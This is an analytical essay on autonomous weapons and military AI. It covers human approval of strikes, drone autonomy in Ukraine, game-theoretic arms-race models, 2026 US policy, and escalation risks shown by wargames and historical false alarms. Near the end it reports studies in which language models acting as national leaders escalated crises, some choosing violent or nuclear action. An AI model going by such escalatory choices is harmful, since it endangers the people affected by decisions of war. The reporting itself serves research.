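The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is a large example of decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement does not establish how carefully those people reviewed each target, and automation bias could make their approval a formality. If that happened, the cause would be how commanders organised the work, because a strike that used to take a day to prepare is still possible if an officer spends ten minutes checking it.

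Militaries also give up human control for reasons other than speed, as they do with sea mines. A moored mine may wait for months, and it explodes when a ship comes close enough, with nobody choosing the ship. In April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf, though whoever laid it had not picked out that ship. Navies accept this loss of control because mines are cheap and can close a strait without anyone guarding it. A 1907 treaty tried to limit the problem by prohibiting unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

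### Ukrainian drones and jamming

Small attack drones in Ukraine also lose human control because of jamming rather than speed. Pilots steer by video from the drone's camera, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone descends towards its target. Some drones now carry software that lets them continue without the link. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds. A pilot could easily make a decision in that time if the link still worked.

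In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. On average, each success would then take fewer than two drones instead of five to ten. An army short of both drones and pilots would want that improvement even if it had plenty of time to make decisions.

The figures deserve some caution because they do not come from a controlled trial, and Bondar relied heavily on people in Ukraine who develop and use the drones and have reasons to emphasise successes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the pilot's skill, which means 20–40% reached them. If the ordinary success rate is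 30%, raising it to 75% multiplies it by two and a half, whereas if the ordinary rate is 15%, the same rise multiplies it by five. The two sources may also count success differently, since a drone can reach a tank without damaging it.

Most of this software only follows a vehicle that the pilot selected before the link failed. Ukraine used drones in a similar way in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators still selected the final targets by hand, while the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

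Both armies also counter jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which lets the pilot steer until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can break, as Horowitz pointed out. Jamming therefore creates pressure to give up human control but does not make it unavoidable.

Russia's V2U is the nearest thing to evidence that a rival has already stopped requiring human approval for attacks. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description may exaggerate what the weapon does in practice. If the description is accurate, the weapon's main appeal again seems to have been that it works where radio control does not.

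### Whether a rival will remove approval

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, gave the best-known American statement of this fear in March 2016. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things "that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete.

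Altmann and Sauer present Work as saying that the race for speed will "inexorably" lead to machines with lethal authority, but the remarks they quote are more tentative. Work said the Pentagon had not fully figured out the problem, and he left open the possibility of competing in other ways, such as with better sensors or more weapons.

Some Chinese military writers also expected combat to eventually become too fast for human minds to follow, according to *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 report for CNAS. They called this point a battlefield "singularity" and expected that commanders would then have to leave much of the decision-making to machines. These were theorists' views, not official policy, and other Chinese writers put more emphasis on people and machines working together.

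Kania also found that Chinese thinking drew heavily on American military programmes. Each side can therefore treat the other's plans as proof that it has to hurry. An American planner can read about the battlefield singularity and conclude that China will delegate decisions to machines, and a Chinese planner can conclude the same about the United States after reading about its drone swarms. Both governments could then remove human approval even though neither initially wanted to.

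Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that the United States can only react to what others do. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she argues that it could help set the rules, and that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions eventually influenced powers that had objected to them. Those treaties have become less reassuring, because in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel mines. They feared Russia, which had never joined it. Speed had nothing to do with their decision, but they gave up a restraint because a rival had not accepted it.

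### The incentives as a game

A two-player game shows what the argument assumes about losses. Suppose each military can keep human approval or remove it. If only one removes it, that side gains 2 from being faster and the other loses 5. The loss is larger than the gain because falling behind might mean losing a war. If both make the same choice, neither is faster. Any military that removes approval also loses 1 from having less control, through accidents, wrong targets and attacks that nobody wanted. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

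| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Military keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **Military removes approval** | 1, −5 | −1, −1 |

The first number in each cell is the military's result and the second is the rival's. The military does better by removing approval whether the rival keeps it (1 instead of 0) or removes it (−1 instead of −5). The same is true for the rival, so both remove approval and end up with −1, when they would each have had 0 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people who believe in an unavoidable race have in mind.

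The result changes if losing control lowers a military's payoff by 3 instead of 1. A military that alone removes approval now gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both sides keep approval, so it would not go first. If its rival has removed approval, though, it would still follow, because −3 is better than −5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides keeping approval and both removing it are each outcomes that can last, and a military's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. This seems to be something like the situation Work described, since he did not want to delegate but could imagine having to if a competitor did.

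If losing control of its weapons lowers a military's payoff by 6, it keeps human approval whatever its rival does, because being slow would hurt it less than losing control.

In the assurance game, even a moderate suspicion that its rival has removed human approval is enough to make a military remove it too. If the military thinks the probability of this is *p*, keeping approval gives it −5*p* on average. Removing approval gives it −1 × (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or −1 − 2*p*, which is better whenever *p* is greater than one in three. Two militaries that would both rather keep approval could therefore both remove it if neither can convince the other that it has kept approval.

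### Proving what software does not do

It is difficult to convince a rival that a weapon remains under human control, because the restraint is in the software. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon might differ from a remotely controlled one by a single checkbox on a screen. The two could look identical from the outside, so the counting and measuring that inspectors use for missiles would not distinguish them. They think no state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. If one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

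They suggest checking for violations afterwards instead. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and every exchange with its operators. If someone suspected a violation, the state that used the weapon would have to give the encrypted records to an international body. The records could also show whether a person had looked at each target for 20 seconds or 2.

A glass box could help enforce a treaty, but it would do less to prevent the race. A worried rival wants to know how a military's weapons will behave in the next war, and the box only records how they were used in a particular attack. The state that used the weapon could also refuse to hand over the records, or lose the box along with the weapon.

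Outsiders can learn something about human control by other means. If drones keep finding new targets after jammers have cut their links, they can evidently select targets without an operator. Staffing provides another clue, since three operators running 1,000 drones could not spend 20 seconds reviewing each target if the drones found 100 a minute. But evidence from jamming mostly appears once a war has started, when it is too late to reassure anyone, and an intelligence agency may misjudge how many operators a unit has.

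### Why militaries might hold back

Horowitz doubts that militaries are eager to give up control. He told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have strong reasons to make sure it works. He would consider an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as the weapons militaries already have. In the terms of the game, he thinks militaries know that losing control would do them serious harm.

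Some military practice supports him. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius family of drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. In a 2023 interview cited by Tan, the company's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether to engage each target. The drones could apparently do more on their own than their users let them. Mistakes can also lead officials to restore control, as when the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement after Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

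But militaries that want effective weapons will not always want to keep human approval. Ukrainian units adopted self-guiding drones because more of them hit their targets. If a drone that selected its own targets destroyed even more tanks with few mistakes, militaries would have the same reason to remove the pilot altogether. Commanders who want to stay in command may not insist on human approval either. A general may lose no control by removing a pilot's approval, and may even feel more in charge if the machines carry out orders exactly. The general's control weakens only when the machines do something the general did not intend.

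Militaries can also misjudge how much they lose by removing human approval. In his 2026 article on strategic stability, Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Later there may be a "trust gap", when it works better than people think. A military in a hype period would remove approval too early, even if it wanted weapons that work, because it would believe it was giving up very little.

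Fear can also outweigh caution. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that risk-averse bureaucracies would be slow to adopt AI for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations. But they expected countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the most willing to accept risky automation. The same reasoning probably applies to conventional war, because a government that expects to lose anyway has less to fear from an unreliable weapon.

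Caution therefore slows militaries in giving up human control, but it slows some more than others. It should be strongest in a rich military at peace, which can take the time to test its weapons. American decisions in 2026 are a useful test of this, because the United States is rich enough to be cautious, although it also fought Iran that year.

### The American targeting doctrine and the human in the loop

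Of the official statements, the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, comes closest to making the whole argument. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting gives two reasons why the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems": the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, which correspond to the first and third premises. In the doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and to increase the tempo of operations.

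The doctrine uses the word "may" to describe a possible future, and it adds several warnings. Commanders must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and they remain responsible for obeying the law of war. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". The doctrine also says that using AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide any.

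A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said human judgment would remain central to every targeting decision.

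These statements describe current practice, so they do not contradict the doctrine. The official's claim is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software that follows fixed rules, because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon can also decide which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a person. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each engagement, so the department could change its practice without violating the directive.

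As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have withdrawn the doctrine or the assurance. It had not published the doctrine, and as of June the latest public version was from 2018.

### The June memorandum

According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update to Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June should ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording protects commanders' authority but does not mention whether a person should approve each attack. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable".

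Outside readers paid more attention to the order to move quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted from cautious governance to fast adoption. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. It also reports that the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Ending those contracts would remove one source of resistance from outside the military.

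The Pentagon did not appear to have published its updated directive by early December. This leaves a gap in the targeting doctrine, which requires ethical guidelines that would fit naturally in the update. Commanders therefore have a public rule from 2023 and a newer, unpublished doctrine that anticipates more autonomy.

Some members of Congress want tighter rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, so the directive would cover software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change".

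### The planned command

In April, Pete Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning one beneath an existing command. By 30 September he was planning a much larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which Military Times reported would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each service would create its own component.

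The command did not yet exist in early December. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command with more limited buying powers. An interim effort called Project Agincourt, which issued the November memo that Vincent reported, is preparing for the command.

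Hegseth justified the plan by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", referring to how fast the Pentagon buys and improves weapons. That speed does not determine whether a person approves each strike. An army that updates its drones every two weeks can still require approval for every one. The speech is therefore poor evidence that the speed of combat is forcing people out of decisions.

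The Pentagon's budget request is equally hard to interpret. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Pentagon requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare. Much of that could pay for drones that people fly by remote control. The Army's guidance of 1 October is more specific, calling for faster work on "autonomous fires", among other systems, so that units have them by the 2028 budget year. The phrase suggests weapons that do more of the shooting by themselves, but a person may still select the targets.

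These decisions make it easier for the United States to remove human approval later, but none of them requires that step. Only one expressly links speed to complete autonomy, and it describes a possible future. The evidence fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, since American officials keep asserting human control while preparing for a rival that might abandon it.

### What China and Russia say

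In 2018 China's diplomats at the UN supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. This sounds stricter than the American position, but the diplomats defined such weapons very narrowly. Among other features, the weapons had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn to exceed what their makers expected. China could therefore support the ban and still field a drone that picked its own targets, as long as it had an off switch.

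China has been more willing to commit itself on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Horowitz cites this as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding unintended war. The promise was also easier to make than one about drones or missile defence, because leaders would usually have minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, and both governments have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. Horowitz lists similar commitments by France and Britain, but not by Russia.

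Russia has called human control important but insists that each state should decide what form it takes, a position that rules out very little. In 2025 it began forming a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. As with the planned American command, the new branch shows that Russia expects to use many more drones, but not how much its commanders will let the drones decide.

Neither China nor Russia appears to have published anything like the American sentence about completely autonomous systems. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the Pentagon did not publish its sentence either. The sentence became public only because Bloomberg saw the document, and foreign reporters are much less likely to see either country's targeting manual.

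## Effects on deterrence, crises and escalation

In a crisis, fast weapons can make waiting more dangerous, which gives leaders a reason to start a war deliberately. Weapons under less human control can start a war that no leader ordered. Either can happen without the other. A fast missile force that fires only on a president's order can make a rival afraid to wait, while a drifting sea mine gives nobody a reason to strike first but can sink the wrong ship.

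### How speed lowers the threshold for attacking

Suppose a government can either strike now or wait. It values continued peace at P, a war in which it strikes first at F, and a war in which its rival strikes first at S. Peace is the best of these outcomes and S the worst. If the government thinks its rival will attack with probability q, waiting is worth on average

q × S + (1 − q) × P,

while striking is worth F whatever the rival was planning. Striking is therefore the better choice when

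q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S).

The following values are invented to illustrate how the threshold moves. With P = 1, F = 0.5 and S = 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, so the government waits unless it is more than 71% sure that an attack is coming. If both sides then acquire weapons that can destroy much of an opposing force before anyone can respond, striking first becomes slightly better (F = 0.6) and being struck first becomes much worse (S = 0), so the threshold falls to 0.40. The government still prefers peace to any war, but it will now attack when it is between 40% and 71% sure that an attack is coming, whereas before it would have waited.

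Most of that fall comes from the fear of losing. The threshold would have dropped to 0.50 if only S had changed, and to 0.57 if only F had changed. Once each side knows the other has a lower threshold, it has more reason to expect an attack, which raises q. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Speed can also raise the threshold if it mainly helps the defender. Suppose both sides have automatic guns and interceptors that stop most of a first strike. S returns to 0.3, F falls to 0.4, and the threshold rises to 0.86. But a missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a victim has left, which makes striking first more attractive. According to Altmann and Sauer, the fear of accidental nuclear war was one reason the Cold War rivals agreed to limit such shields.

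The model leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as dispersing their forces, negotiating or calling an ally. Political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three wars in more than a century and a half had started because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Autonomous weapons could make such wars more common, but from a low base.

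### Mistaken engagements

Reduced control adds a risk that does not depend on anyone's fear of attack. Suppose, again for illustration, that whenever two rivals' armed autonomous systems meet, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them mistakenly opens fire. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken engagement in 500 encounters is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

A mistaken engagement may not lead to war. If 2% did, the same 500 encounters would have about a 1% chance of causing one. Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often increased tension between countries but have not led to escalation. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled the case in 1996.

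Mistakes by machines may be harder to contain because they may not be independent. Drones that run the same software share its faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that makes 1% of encounters go wrong, and that without the flaw it makes no mistakes. The average error rate is then 0.1% per encounter, and the chance of any mistake in 500 encounters is about 10%. But if the flaw exists, those 500 encounters will produce about five mistaken attacks. A rival might accept an apology for one mistaken attack, but would see five in different places as deliberate.

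Speed also makes reduced human control more dangerous because it leaves a government less time to explain a mistake. An admiral who learns within ten minutes that a drone has fired in error can call the other side before it retaliates. If the other side's weapons return fire automatically, the admiral has to explain an exchange of fire, and each government may believe that the other began it. Horowitz adds that it is hard to show that an attack caused by software was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack could also blame the software.

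### Interacting swarms and the flash crash

Altmann and Sauer's main argument about escalation is that two swarms deployed close together in a severe crisis could start fighting by accident. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that reacts too late may be destroyed. The software might misclassify the glint of the sun as a rocket flame, or an opponent's sudden turn as the start of an attack, and fire. The other swarm would then respond to a real attack. Neither military could have tested beforehand how the two swarms would interact, since neither has the other's software.

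The argument draws on two cases involving commercial software. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. According to the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed it, one program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made some sense on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% in every round.

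The more serious case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. High-speed trading programs played an essential part. Automatic circuit breakers then suspended trading and prevented further damage. On the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the main share index, a five-second pause was enough for prices to stabilise.

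The 2010 flash crash shows that programs can interact in ways none of their owners intended, and too quickly for people to intervene. It is a weaker guide to what would happen next in a military crisis, where the damage would be harder to stop and undo. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that no authority has similar power over rival states. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades in 2010, whereas military losses such as a sunken ship cannot be reversed.

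In other respects the military situation is better than the market one. A sell order crosses a market in a fraction of a second, but weapons have to travel. Two swarms 200 metres apart and closing at 100 metres a second meet in two seconds, too soon for people to intervene, but two ships 100 kilometres apart have more than five minutes before a missile flying at 300 metres a second can arrive. Attacks on computer networks are an exception, since nothing has to move. A swarm also runs out of ammunition, whereas nothing limited the price of the textbook. After two swarms had destroyed each other, someone would normally have to order other forces into the fight, unless the software controlled those forces as well.

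The danger depends heavily on how close together the weapons are and how much each system controls. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would limit or prevent encounters between swarms and prohibit targeting nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of capability. Keeping a minimum distance between patrols in peacetime would sacrifice much less capability, although a government might abandon the rule in a crisis, when it was most needed. Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, because the danger comes from the two sides' programs interacting.

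### Conventional defeat and nuclear posture

The most dangerous effect of speed may be on weapons that are not autonomous at all. Horowitz warns that a government could come to fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might even die or lose contact with their forces before they could make one. That fear would make two policies more attractive:

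- **Launch on warning:** leaders fire their missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive.
- **Pre-delegation:** leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, such as when the capital no longer responds.

Launch on warning saves missiles from destruction on the ground, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Pre-delegating launch authority allows retaliation even if the leaders are dead, but it also lets more people start a war, each with only a partial view of what is happening.

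Ballistic missiles take between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, depending on where they are launched. If sensors need 3 minutes to detect a launch, officers need 5 to confirm it, and orders need another 5 to reach the crews and take effect, a president would have 17 minutes to decide about a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive and no time for one that takes 10. Fast conventional weapons could make this worse by attacking the radars and communications that the warning depends on. Some countries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so even an attack meant only to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

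Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that faster conventional war would have this effect. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, as NATO did throughout the Cold War, so their plans allow for quick decisions under stress. A country that loses a conventional war quickly can still retaliate with nuclear weapons if those weapons survive.

Few analysts expect governments to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. A 2022 article in War on the Rocks described a broad but fragile consensus against it among experts and nuclear-armed states. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate the decision, and that the greater danger is that machine speed, miscalculation and arms racing will lead people to choose war. Even a person with full authority over the launch could have only a few minutes to decide.

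### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, signalled that American missiles had been launched, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018). The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

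Petrov had information that the computer did not use. The system showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more. He also knew the system was new, and he did not entirely trust it. He later said he had never been sure that the alarm was false. His doubts were useful because he had a few minutes to act on them and his orders left him room for judgment.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may overstate Petrov's role, because he did not control the Soviet missiles. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning, and Soviet ground radars would have detected no attack. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, at a time of high tension, and an officer would have told them the warning was real.

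Oko did not use machine learning. A modern warning system that used it might make fewer mistakes, but Horowitz points out that its designers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. It could therefore fail in situations nobody thought to simulate. If it worked well for years, governments might also reduce the number of watch officers, and automation bias could stop those who remained from doubting its alarms as Petrov doubted Oko's.

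### Perimeter and the automatic threat

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear strike if its leaders were already dead. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. In most versions, people in a bunker still had to act, so the evidence does not show that Perimeter could start a nuclear war by itself.

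Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who trust that their forces will retaliate even if the leadership is killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In the model, a rival that knows about the system also has a lower F, since even a perfectly timed attack on Moscow would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviet government never announced Perimeter, and Western analysts learned about it mainly in the 1990s. The system could hardly have deterred Americans who did not know it existed, though it may have calmed Soviet leaders.

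An announced autonomous system could strengthen a threat by removing the leader's choice about whether to respond, so a defender could gain from having less control. Suppose a state would gain 2 by seizing an island and lose 10 if the defender responded with force. The state should hold back if it thinks the chance of a response is above one in six. If it believes a human leader would respond only 10% of the time, because the island is not worth fighting over, it attacks. If it believes autonomous weapons around the island would respond 90% of the time, it stays away.

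*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this idea to a naval blockade. The defender switches its uncrewed vessels to autonomous mode and announces that they will attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the weapons will reliably do as the defender claims and whether the approaching navy understands the warning.

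| | The approaching navy understands the warning | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons reliably attack** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons may not attack as claimed** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, because both sides know what will happen. But it is hard to achieve. He also argues that autonomous weapons are difficult to predict, which would put most of them in the bottom row. The approaching navy also cannot see the software setting. Even if it believes the announcement, it may test whether a person will give way after all, because the defender can switch the weapons back to human control. A threat the defender could not withdraw would be more convincing, but it would also apply to a fishing boat that strayed too close.

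*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) used survey experiments to test whether people find a nuclear threat more believable if an automated system would carry it out, and whether they become more willing to back down. In a scenario about a Russian invasion of Estonia, answers from British members of parliament and the public supported both hypotheses. But backing down in office is much harder than saying in a survey that one's country should, so leaders may be less willing to do it than these answers suggest. The study also described likely drawbacks, including a greater sense of threat, more support for military spending and less support for nuclear disarmament. A threat could therefore succeed in one crisis and leave the country that made it facing a better-armed opponent in the next.

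### RAND's 2020 wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a wargame they ran, set in a future when autonomous systems were common and both sides used large numbers of them. One team played China, and others played the United States and its allies. China relied heavily on a central AI system for its decisions and still had many crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and put more machines at the front.

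According to an account of the game published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI. The United States and Japan then exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, and on its AI's advice sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the American players, and the blockade failed.

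China next used submarines and drones to try to stop Japanese civilian shipping, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American team said it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

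RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The published sequence of moves more clearly supports two other explanations. First, the American players could not work out what the blockade by one destroyer meant, so it failed as a signal. Second, the Chinese players seem to have regarded uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-stakes targets, while the allies treated the attacks as a reason to sink a submarine. The ships with fully autonomous defences, which had the fastest reactions in the early moves, provoked no attack.

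The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A person who sees an enemy ship turn away may recognise an offer to de-escalate, while software that classifies ships by type and distance will register only that the ship has moved.

RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because an attacker has to kill someone to get past them. But losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. Escalation seemed least likely where people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely where machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The first arrangement had a drawback, because the allies in the game left the initiative to China.

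The point about uncrewed losses fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying that it might have killed 150 people and was not proportionate to shooting down an uncrewed aircraft. A drone has no crew aboard whether or not its software selects targets, so this case and much of the game's escalation are weak evidence about the effects of autonomy itself.

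RAND called the report exploratory, and a single game cannot establish what caused the escalation. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or left the cargo ship alone. The researchers had no comparison game with slower weapons or more human control, so it is unknown whether the same players would have escalated anyway.

### Newer games and experiments

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves in much the same way whatever the players knew. The result counts against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI is enough to make people rush. It is weaker evidence about speed, since the games did not vary how quickly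 weapons fired.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players could let an AI-enabled weapon fire automatically or restrict it to finding targets. The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and how well its crews were trained, and later in the scenario a misfire killed or injured Chinese personnel. Because players chose the firing mode themselves, those who picked automatic fire may already have been more willing to take risks. The study mainly compared the experts with language models that simulated them.

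In a December 2023 game at George Mason University, a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis, one with people making the decisions and the other with AI. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the AI council was more defensive and signalled that it was trying to limit confrontation. The Chinese team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI, but backed down against the people. This suggests that a cautious AI can invite an attack that more aggressive human leaders would deter. However, the "Chinese" players were Americans, and with only one game of each kind, the results could easily have differed for other reasons.

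Other experiments have found language models more inclined to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders. All five escalated at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In September 2026, War on the Rocks published a proposal for repeating controlled games many times, because nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. These experiments concern models that make political decisions, a very different task from selecting a tank for a drone to attack.

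None of these studies isolates speed. A good test would give randomly chosen groups the same crisis and the same weapons. Some groups' weapons would fire in seconds while others' would fire only after an hour, and the test would separately vary whether a person had to approve each attack. With enough groups, researchers could see whether speed, reduced control or the combination made war more likely. Players would still know that nobody was going to die, so they might not act as they would in a real crisis.

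A separate RAND study of emerging technologies found that a single technology usually contributes to deterrence failure without being its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies worsen an existing problem. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical of the hype that AI will transform deterrence.

### Horowitz's theory of confidence and trust

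Horowitz wrote in 2026 that there was no empirical basis yet for settling whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. Militaries have only begun to use AI in their nuclear forces, and there are good arguments on both sides. He argues that both sides may be right at different times and about different countries.

The differences between countries depend mainly on second-strike forces. As Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019, a government that is confident it could retaliate has less reason than others to accept risky automation. In the model, if the other side has a secure second-strike force, F falls almost to zero because an attacker would suffer terrible retaliation. With F = 0.05 and S = 0, a government would have to be 95% sure of an attack before striking first.

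AI might weaken that security by making hidden weapons easier to find. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Horowitz doubts that this will soon allow a disarming strike, because an attacker would have to find the weapons, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. It would also have to destroy nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be about 8%. Even at 99% each, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40%. But a nervous government may react to what it thinks its rival can do, even if it is wrong.

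Uncrewed nuclear weapons could increase or reduce stability. In 2018 President Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that might wait near an enemy's coast for years. Such a weapon could make retaliation more certain for a country with few submarines, but it would have no crew to correct a mistake. American commanders preferred to plan for a crewed B-21 bomber, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

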